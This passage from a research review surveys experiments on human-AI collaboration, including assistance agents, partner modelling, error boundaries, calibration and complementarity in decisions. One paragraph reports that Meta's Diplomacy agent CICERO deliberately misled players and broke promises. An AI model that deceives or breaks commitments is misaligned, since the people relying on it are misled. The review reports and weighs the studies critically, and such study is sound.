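| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
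| Real participants | – | 80% |

The efficient builders were too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. Adding planning brought it almost to a human pace and left its predictions nearly as good. Assistants that had practised with this kind of model also tended to do best with the other models, while those that had practised with efficient builders did worst. One of the efficient builders approximates the Boltzmann-rational human assumed in the formal models, and it was among the least useful practice partners.

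When the chosen model played the human, the AssistanceZero agent cut the human's blocks from 245 to 179. For comparison, the researchers trained two other agents with methods similar to those commonly used for language models. One predicted the human's next action, much as a code editor suggests the rest of a line, and the other also imitated an expert assistant. Each reduced the human's blocks by only about five.

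Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the agent that imitated an expert, with the AssistanceZero agent and with an expert human, in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitating agent's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). Several noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

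These participants knew in full detail what they wanted to build. People who plan a house or a trip often discover part of their goal along the way, and an agent can't be trained on a goal that nobody has written down. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by using a collection of task descriptions, one language model that plays the user and another that judges whether the task is complete. How well the agent works with people would then depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones.

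### A language model that describes its partner

An agent that uses a language model can record its beliefs about the human as text, rather than as probabilities like AssistanceZero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, used the small language model GPT-4o mini for an agent that makes burgers with a human in a game based on Overcooked. At regular intervals, a *theory of mind* module described the human's habits and intentions and recommended how the agent should adapt. In one case, it wrote that the player seemed to work on the most urgent orders first.

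The researchers recruited 80 people and analysed data from 68. Each played three games with the module switched on and three with it off. For a separate comparison, the researchers divided participants by who could send messages. The table gives the mean of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither partner | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the human | 175.6 | 168.5 |
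| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both partners | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module had no significant effect on the score, but participants felt that the agent understood them better with it, by about a third of a standard deviation (p < 0.001).

In an earlier test with an artificial partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues took this as proof that the module helps, but with only ten games each, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. If the improvement was real, people may have made up for the less attentive agent, as Carroll and colleagues' participants did with self-play agents.

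The pairs that could not send messages scored highest. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and participants reported that messages distracted them from cooking. But both partners could see the whole kitchen, so they could learn little from a message except what the other intended, and they could often infer that from the other's movements. The result is weak evidence about tasks in which the partners see different things, as the traveller and her booking agent did.

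These kitchens also simplify coordination, which makes it easier to study. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025) notes that cooks in the common research versions often move on a grid or in discrete steps, and that the recipes are fixed in advance. In an ordinary kitchen, friends swap tasks whenever a pot boils over or someone needs a hand. The paper judged that agents of the time could not cooperate in this way.

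### Comparing predictions with what people were thinking

A written description of a partner may sound plausible and still be wrong, so researchers need to know what the partner was thinking to check it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected data on what people were thinking from 25 pairs of people. One partner, the guide, had a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, had to draw the route on a map that showed only the landmarks. They communicated by text, and in about half of the pairs the guide could watch the drawing in progress.

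The researchers interrupted the pairs three times to ask about the shared goal, the partner's intentions and the reasons for their own actions. Afterwards, each participant answered the same questions for each of their own actions. The dataset contains 2,987 actions with these answers. Participants gave most of the answers from memory, so some may be explanations they came up with later.

Six language models then had to predict what a participant would do and think next. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the type of the follower's next action, such as drawing, erasing or writing, 56 percent of the time when the guide could see the drawing and 59 percent of the time when the guide could not. Giving it the participant's account of their thinking raised these figures by only two percentage points.

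The models predicted what followers thought their partner intended more accurately than they predicted followers' reasons for their own actions. The four models with no special training on the dataset were right 67 to 76 percent of the time about what followers thought their partner intended, and 52 to 60 percent of the time about followers' own reasons. For guides, who planned the route largely in their heads, accuracy on their own reasons was only 23 to 32 percent.

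Even the higher figures are only a little above what a model would have scored by always giving the same answer, because participants in the test sessions described their partner as understood and aligned with them for about 65 percent of actions on average. A small model trained on the dataset reached 84 percent for followers. A larger one trained in the same way did worse, and with so few pairs it is hard to know how well either would do with new people.

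The pairs felt more aligned when the guide could see the drawing, but their routes were no more accurate. On average, 65 percent of the drawing was on the correct route, compared with 67 percent when the guide couldn't see it. As with the burger-making agent, a stronger sense of mutual understanding did not come with a better result. All the pairs were human, so the data also can't show what people believe about an agent.

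### Partners whose goals partly conflict

In all these games, the partners shared a score. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) instead studied repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has their own payoff. Their algorithm, S#, computes a set of strategies from the payoffs. Some offer the partner a deal and punish them for breaking it, while others adapt to what the partner does. When a strategy earns less than S# has learned to expect, S# tries another. It also sends simple messages that propose deals, threaten punishment or comment on what has just happened.

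Across three studies with 220 participants, people rarely established lasting cooperation with S# or with each other when they could not send messages. With messages, people cooperated about as often with S# as with each other. Two copies of S# cooperated most, mainly because they kept their agreements, which people often did not. The messages were free to send and not binding, which makes them weaker than the commitments in Zhu and colleagues' mechanism, but they worked with real people. Because the players met repeatedly, anyone who broke a deal could expect to face consequences later.

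Diplomacy is a harder case. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves simultaneously. They need allies, but no agreement is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) presented CICERO, an agent from Meta that negotiates in ordinary language. CICERO predicts the other players' moves from the conversation and the board, and plans its own with a version of piKL, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues later used for simulated humans. A language model then writes messages that fit the planned moves. In 40 online games with 82 people, CICERO averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

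Meta described CICERO as largely honest because its messages were meant to reflect what it planned at the time. But it made a new plan each turn, and earlier promises did not bind it. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI deception* that it also misled people deliberately. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move against England, then offered England support in the area that it and Germany planned to attack. This example shows that CICERO could deceive, but a few selected conversations can't show how often it did.

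In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further Diplomacy games, with more than 200 hours of human play in total. CICERO consistently outplayed people, but the researchers attribute this to its strategy and found it weak at both deception and persuasion. An agent that is poor at deception can still break its promises. Diplomacy players expect this of one another, but a traveller would not expect it of their agent after it promised to hold a seat.

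## Laboratory experiments on what people believe an AI can do

People who cook with an agent in Overcooked can watch it move and adjust to its habits. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program sees only its answer. To decide whether to rely on it, she needs to know the program's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Knowing its overall accuracy isn't enough, because if it is right for 80 percent of patients and she doesn't know which ones, she can't overrule its mistakes without also overruling some of its correct answers.

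### Learning where an AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary. In an online game set on an assembly line, players decide whether each passing object is defective. They can accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or press "compute", which always gives the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, while computing earns nothing. The game assigns defects at random, so players can't learn to spot them. They can only learn when Marvin fails, for example whenever the object is a small circle.

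If Marvin is right 80 percent of the time, a player who always accepts earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as one who always computes. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents.

Players saw the result after each object and improved with practice, but often indirectly. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red ones. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to distrust it on those, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter.

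Bansal and colleagues varied how simple Marvin's errors were. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also fell when the objects had more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider.

They also varied how consistent the errors were. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the rule but was always right about all other objects. This made learning harder, though players still improved. In another version, he failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of all others, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

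The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule earned 4 cents when he was always right about such objects. With a 15 percent error rate, it earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, and a single error cancelled four successes. Players therefore had less to gain from accepting and needed more rounds to notice that accepting was worthwhile.

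The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of the excluded workers may have tried but failed to learn the rule, so the remaining scores probably overstate how well people learn. The game also gave workers immediate feedback and a perfect alternative to the AI, and doctors usually have neither. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

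### When a more accurate AI lowers the score

What a user has learned about an AI's error boundary can become wrong as soon as the developer updates the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 percent but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

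The payoffs in Marvin's game show how much this can cost a player. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the player knows that Marvin fails on exactly those. She computes the blue squares, accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 320 cents. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent.

| Marvin's errors | Correct answers | Score if the player keeps her old habit | Score once she has learned the new errors |
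|---|---|---|---|
| No update: 20 blue squares | 80 | 320 | 320 |
| Update: 15 of the 20 blue squares | 85 | 320 | 340 |
| Update: 15 red circles | 85 | 20 | 340 |

In the last row, she accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, which gives 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. The pair has lost almost its entire score even though Marvin has improved by five percentage points. Compared with no update, each round she plays by her old habit costs 3 cents, while each round after she has relearned gains only 0.2 cents. She therefore needs 15 rounds after relearning to make up for one round of misplaced trust.

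Bansal and colleagues ran this experiment with 150 objects and the same increase in accuracy after the 75th. When Marvin's remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, players did better than without an update. When it made errors in new places, they did worse than with the old, less accurate version. Scores dropped just after the update and then stabilized as players learned the new rule. With only 75 rounds left, players had little time to benefit from the higher accuracy, so the result applies best to systems that developers update often or whose errors are rare and hard to learn from.

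The researchers measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For the red circles above, it is 65/80, or 81 percent. Compatibility can be lower after ordinary retraining. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second version was better at ranking cases by risk in every test, but its compatibility with the first was only 40 to 76 percent. That is a large increase in training data, though, and routine updates may change less.

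Their remedy is to make new errors more expensive during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

With a moderate λ, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a real loss. Some new errors do no harm because they occur in cases where the user doesn't trust the AI anyway. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on this by fitting the penalty to each user. It reports better trade-offs on average, but the improvement ranged from about 4 percent for one user in its data to about 60 percent for another.

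A developer could also tell people where the new version fails. If someone told the player in the example about the red circles, she would earn 340 cents immediately. This is harder with a real classifier, because its errors can seldom be described in one sentence.

### Judging one task by another

A language model can do too many tasks for anyone to try them all, so people have to judge where it will make mistakes by generalising from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to do this the *human generalization function*.

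A better model can be less useful when people generalise from what they see it do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may assume it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers are wrong.

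To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. For most pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers increasingly used pairs that were likely to prompt a change. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

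BERT, a small language model, predicted from the text whether someone would change their estimate. Given one case in which a person changed their estimate and one in which a person didn't, it scored the first higher about 81 percent of the time. It predicted that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a correct one (32 percent).

The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight language models. For each pair of questions, the score is

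yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers the new question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. The weight α says how much worse it is to use a wrong answer than to pass up a correct one. A person with α = 1 uses the model if she is at least 50 percent sure of it, and one with α = 99 only if she is at least 99 percent sure. The researchers divided the result by the highest possible score for each model.

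At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. At 99 percent, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because they inspire false confidence.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. That average was about 38 percent for GPT-4 and 39 percent for Alpaca, a very small difference for a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score is also divided by each model's highest possible score, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score at this threshold. Nobody in the study chose which questions to give to which model.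 A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is no guide to current ones. But people's tendency to generalise from one task to another doesn't depend on a particular model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this tendency using an AI with pre-written answers. The 240 participants worked with it on three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30 percent of the time when judging grammar, 60 percent when planning a trip and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

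Participants carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture task at 85 percent would therefore start the next task about 13 points above someone who finished the grammar task at 40 percent. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. This is debatable, because a system that handles one task well may be more likely to handle another well, and a new user has little else to go on. But carrying beliefs over does harm when an AI's abilities are as uneven as in this experiment.

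Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60 percent of the time and gives that belief the weight of four earlier answers. One correct answer should raise the estimate by (100 − 60)/(4 + 1) = 8 points, to 68 percent, but someone who revises half as far reaches only 64. The researchers inferred the weight of each participant's initial belief by asking what they would think if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. The benchmark therefore depends partly on participants' own predictions, and they revised their beliefs less than they had said they would. Many participants answered these two questions inconsistently, but the results were similar under less strict rules for excluding them.

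Beliefs about the AI then influenced whether people let it answer. With self-confidence held constant, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21 percent, while 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14 percent. Each level of accuracy was used in only one task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task. The grammar task was also a yes-or-no question, so an AI that is right 30 percent of the time does worse than random guessing.

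### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

People would need to generalise less if the AI indicated which answers to doubt. The probability a language model assigns to its answer provides some of this information, because it tracks reasonably well how likely the answer is to be right, but users normally see only the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence distinguish the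 model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The second gap matters more for deciding when to rely on an answer. If 60 of 100 answers are right and a user gives each a 60 percent chance of being right, she is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which to check. In Marvin's game, accepting an answer pays only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, so she would compute every time and earn nothing.

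People overestimated how often the answers were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. People used to easier questions may have expected higher accuracy, so the overestimate could be smaller on everyday questions.

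In a second experiment, the explanations began with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when this wording matched the model's internal confidence. The method can convey only that internal confidence, so it doesn't warn people about errors made with high confidence. Better judgements of the AI also help the pair only if they lead to better decisions.

### Better understanding without better results

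Beliefs about a partner can affect a team even when the partner's ability stays the same. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert controlled the "AI" in teams that believed they were working with a machine. These teams did significantly worse than teams that knew all their members were human (F(1,20) = 23.3, p = 0.0001), though not on easy tasks. An expert pretending to be a machine may behave differently from an ordinary teammate, so the difference may not come from belief alone.

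Correcting people's beliefs about what an AI can do seems likely to help. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) began by estimating how much a team could gain from knowing its members' skills, using five simulated agents that search a ship for damage. Four were each very good at one kind of repair and below average at the others, while the fifth was moderately good at all of them. Teams whose agents knew one another's skills and swapped jobs accordingly finished 46 percent faster in an easy scenario and 43 percent faster in a hard one than teams that couldn't swap. Agents that also took workload and distance into account were slower than those that considered only skill, probably because badly chosen thresholds for refusing a job kept them from using the extra information well.

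In the main experiment, each person worked with two agents on the ship task and on a simulated rescue from collapsed buildings. In one task, the agents gave reasons, such as being too busy, when they asked someone to take over a job or refused one. In the other task, they gave no reasons. The researchers recruited 44 people and analysed data from 36.

Participants who had heard the reasons were better at predicting whether an agent would hand over or accept a job, with a mean score of 0.74 compared with 0.59 (p = 0.030). They also gave more valid arguments for such decisions, an average of 7.67 compared with 4.67. But they were no better at saying which agent was best at which job. The improvement in prediction needs confirmation because there were seven measures. If the measures are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one will fall below p = 0.05 by luck.

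Schadd and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't improve team performance, but they report only questionnaire ratings for the teams with people. Completion times might have shown a benefit that didn't appear in the ratings. Participants rated the collaboration as equally fluent with and without explanations. For mental effort, the researchers report no significant effect in the text, but their statistical table gives p = 0.012.

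*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) did measure performance, with a much larger sample. Participants played a worker walking across a grid to one of four stations. An agent, the fetcher, had to infer the station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher cut that station's probability to a twentieth and rescaled the rest. It committed to a station once that station's probability reached about 95 percent. One group of participants always saw which stations the fetcher had not ruled out, another could see this by pressing a button, and a third never saw it. Pairs scored better the fewer steps they needed.

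The three groups, with 279 people in the analysis, performed almost identically (F = 0.036, p = 0.965). They also took about the same time and reported similar mental effort and satisfaction (p = 0.11 for satisfaction). The claim that sharing the fetcher's guesses improved people's impression of the collaboration is based on their written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. In the group that never saw the guesses, 36 percent expressed confusion about the fetcher. In the group that always saw them, 49 percent described trying to influence it.

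Sample size doesn't explain this result well. With about 93 people per group, the study would usually have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. It could have missed a smaller difference, but the scores show no sign of one. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people at critical moments without raising their average effort.

A simpler explanation is that the information didn't change what people had to do. In the group that never saw the guesses, 40 percent said they tried to signal their destination early, which is a good strategy. Everyone could also watch the fetcher walk, and played each layout three times. If most people found a good route this way, there was little left to improve. Schadd and colleagues' participants could also see their teammates at work, but they scored only 40 to 56 percent of the maximum when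 matching jobs to agents, so they had much more to learn. On the ship, however, they could finish every repair themselves, which gave them less reason to use what they learned.

In Marvin's game, by contrast, what players knew about the AI's errors determined whether they accepted its recommendation or computed the answer themselves. Both changes that raised scores were changes to the AI. Bansal and colleagues either made its errors simpler or gave it an update that introduced no new ones. Teaching people about an agent can also work. It did with the table-clearing robot that failed on purpose, because the robot's partners learned something that changed what they had to do.

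## Laboratory experiments on information that only one partner has

Players in Marvin's game could not judge the objects themselves, so they could help only by learning when to overrule him. People who work with an AI often have information that the AI lacks, such as how ill a patient looks or what state a house is in. Experiments show that this information can make a pair better than either partner alone, but people use only part of it to improve joint decisions.

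### A photograph the model cannot see

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI trained on sales listings. The AI used each house's street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these facts, and some also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI never received. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted it to produce the pair's answer. The researchers recruited 120 people and analysed data from 101, of whom 48 had the photographs.

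| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | \$251,282 | \$200,510 |
| AI alone | \$163,080 | \$163,080 |
| Person and AI together | \$160,095 | \$148,009 |
| Whichever separate estimate was closer | \$120,085 | \$101,110 |

With the photograph, the pairs did significantly better than the AI alone (d = 0.68, p < 0.001), although people alone did much worse than the AI. Without it, the pairs' small lead over the AI could be due to chance. The photograph reduced the error of people working alone by about \$51,000, but the pairs' error by only about \$12,000. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a photograph also shows information the AI already has, such as the house's approximate size.

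The last row shows the error from always choosing the closer of the two estimates. Hemmer and colleagues call the difference between this and the AI's error the *inherent complementarity potential*. With the photograph, it was \$61,970 per house. Participants realised 45 percent of it, gaining \$27,860 per house by moving towards their own estimate when it was better than the AI's. But they also lost a net \$12,789 per house, mainly by ending up further from the truth than the AI on other houses. Without the photograph, the potential was smaller and participants realised 34 percent of it.

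This potential is a hard standard to meet because it includes lucky guesses. Two equally good estimators will each be closer some of the time, and neither can know when. Even when the person and the AI had the same facts, the potential was \$42,995.

### An AI with different abilities

In their second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues gave both partners the same information but varied what the AI was good at. The 144 people in the analysis sorted 15 distorted images into 16 categories, such as dogs and cars. Seventy-six people worked with an ordinary AI, and 68 worked with one that the researchers had trained to do well on images people find hard. Each AI misclassified four of the 15 images, and people alone were wrong about 30 percent of the time. Pairs were wrong 24.7 percent of the time with the ordinary AI and 14.6 percent of the time with the specially trained AI.

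With the second AI, at least one partner was right 98 percent of the time. When only the person was right, the pair gave the correct answer 89 percent of the time. People may find it easier to know when to trust themselves about dogs than about house prices, because they can often tell whether they recognise a dog. Even so, participants replaced enough correct AI answers with wrong ones to lower accuracy by a net 10 percentage points.

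The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs were equally accurate but made different errors. On the full set of test images, the first AI was wrong 26.66 percent of the time and the second 33.75 percent. The experiment shows that people can use a partner whose strengths differ from theirs, but it does not show that this kind of training would help with images that were not selected this way.

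### Reminding people what the model lacks

People might use their extra information better if they knew which facts the AI didn't have. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) with 664 people who estimated the prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and an estimate from a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish.

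One group received no hint about which facts the model lacked. A second group read about them at the start, and a third also saw a reminder with every house. Everyone learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses. The researchers compared the groups on the last 12 houses, for which participants did not learn the true price.

In all three groups, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's. The average improvement was \$17,466 with no hint, \$15,560 with the initial notice and \$20,226 with constant reminders. The hints did not significantly change accuracy overall. But the reminders made the estimates of people with more experience of browsing houses follow a combination of the model's estimate and the three missing facts more closely.

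The initial notice seemed to make less experienced people's estimates slightly worse, but this result is only just significant. Each person made 12 estimates, and the analysis allowed for differences between houses but not between people, so it may make small effects look more certain than they are.

Participants hardly needed the reminders. They could scan eight facts in seconds, and they learned which ones mattered from the feedback on the first 12 houses. Across all groups, 80 percent of participants mentioned using at least one of the facts the model lacked. Holstein and colleagues expect reminders to help more where people have hundreds of facts and no immediate feedback, as staff on child-abuse hotlines do. Nobody in the experiment worked without the model, so the results can't show whether the pairs also did better than people working alone.

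### Counting a fact twice

Even someone who knows which facts the model lacks can adjust its estimate by the wrong amount. If the model uses facts X and the person also knows Z, the right adjustment is

E(price | X, Z) − E(price | X)

Here E(price | X) is the average price of houses with the features X. People are more likely to learn from experience how much prices differ with Z if everything else is ignored. That difference can be far too large, because Z may be correlated with facts the model already uses.

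Suppose the model estimates \$300,000 for a house, without data on its modern heating or its poor finish. Houses with modern heating sell for \$40,000 more on average, but mostly because they are newer, and the estimate already accounts for the year of construction. Given that year, the heating adds only \$3,000. The poor finish takes off \$25,000, so the house is worth \$278,000. A buyer who adds \$40,000 for the heating, and wrongly assumes that the estimate already accounts for the finish, arrives at \$340,000. She has more information than the model, but her error is \$62,000 and the model's is \$22,000.

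Holstein and colleagues warn of such double counting, but they did not observe it. In their experiment, heating type was the feature most likely to be double counted, because it predicted prices well by itself but added only 0.8 percent to the model's accuracy. However, only 4 percent of participants mentioned using it, and 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating type. Double counting is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for unused information.

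There is better evidence for the uncertainty that could cause it. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which hotline staff said they were unsure what information their risk model had. Some people may also react by rejecting the model altogether. One experienced participant ignored the model's estimates partly because it lacked some information, and so lost the information it did have. The agreement protocols described earlier avoid these problems by assuming that each partner's revisions are calibrated.

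### Testing whether a person adds information

Before combining a person's judgement with a model's, it makes sense to check whether the person knows anything that the model's inputs don't contain. Comparing their accuracy doesn't settle this, because a person who uses extra information may still make more errors than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test for this and applies it to emergency-room doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score for these patients, uses nine facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin.

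The test starts from the assumption that the doctor adds nothing:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

If the doctor's decision Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y among patients with the same inputs X, swapping her decisions between two such patients should make no difference on average. Suppose there are four pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have the same inputs to the score.

| Pair | Doctor's decisions | Who had a serious event | Errors | Errors after a swap |
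|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admit A, discharge B | A | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Admit A, discharge B | A | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Admit A, discharge B | B | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Admit both | A | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three errors. A computer swaps the decisions within each pair with probability one half, recounts the errors, and repeats this many times. Swapping pair 4 never changes the count, and the other three pairs have eight equally likely combinations. One of these gives fewer errors than the doctor made, and three give the same number. If ties count as half, random swapping does as well as the doctor 2.5 times out of 8, or 31 percent of the time, so these four pairs are no evidence that she had information beyond the score.

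The hospital data covered 3,617 patients. In 100 identical pairs, a swap would have added errors in five and removed them in one (p = 0.061). In 1,000 pairs, it would have added errors in 42 and removed them in two (p < 0.001). The doctors evidently used information beyond the nine inputs.

Only 55 percent of the doctors' decisions were right in hindsight. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79 percent of the time, but it would also have sent home 27 percent of the patients who had a serious event. The doctors sent home only about 1 percent of those patients because they admitted 86 percent of all patients. Their decisions therefore seldom showed which of two similar patients worried them more, and only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could affect the test.

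A positive result doesn't mean that only a human could supply the missing information. For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, but a better model could if the hospital recorded it. The outcome measure also includes urgent treatment in hospital, which patients could receive only if the doctor admitted them, so her decisions to admit could look better than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist usually chose the treatment and the outcome also included deaths and readmissions within 30 days.

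### Letting a program make the adjustment

The test shows that doctors add information on average, but not for which patients. When Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the patients by the nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They therefore form larger groups of patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every such model f,

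|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. This means that within the group, the model's predictions have almost no linear relationship with the outcome. With small decision trees as the chosen type of model, seven groups were enough.

Within each group, a program can learn from past cases how much the doctor's decision should change the prediction. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients in a group had a serious event. The doctor wanted to admit 80 patients, of whom 38 had an event, and to discharge 20, of whom two did. For a new patient in this group, the program predicts a risk of 47.5 percent if she wants to admit them and 10 percent if she wants to discharge them. She doesn't need to know which of her reasons overlap with the model's inputs, because the program calculates the adjustment from past outcomes.

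Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) report in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that this approach can identify in advance the cases in which human judgement helps, even when an algorithm is more accurate on average. However, it leaves the final decision to the algorithm, whereas in medicine and social work a human usually makes it.

### The average over 106 studies

In most experiments, human-AI pairs do worse than Hemmer and colleagues' participants did. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that pairs in these studies did better on average than unaided humans but significantly worse than the better of the two partners alone.

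A person working with an AI can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person 70 percent. If she replaces its answers with her own in a random fifth of cases, the pair is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 percent of the time, which is 16 points above her own accuracy and 4 points below the AI's. The meta-analysis fits this pattern, since working together was more beneficial when the human was initially the better partner, and human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was better.

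The kind of task also matters. According to Tong's (2026) *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, meta-analytic evidence shows that human-AI pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone in decision tasks but do better together when they create content. This may be because a decision usually requires choosing between two answers, whereas a writer can keep the AI's good paragraphs and rewrite the rest.

A hospital choosing between a doctor, a model and the two together may not know in advance which partner is better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that researchers can establish complementarity only after the outcomes are known, so it doesn't help anyone judge a decision as they make it. An average over many tasks is also weak evidence about a particular doctor who has information the model lacks.

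The studies in the meta-analysis also predate the models of 2025 and 2026. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, involving people may lower accuracy on more of them, except where people have useful information of their own. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) still says that pairs often do worse than the best individual, but it is a position paper based on earlier studies.

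### Work that takes more than one answer

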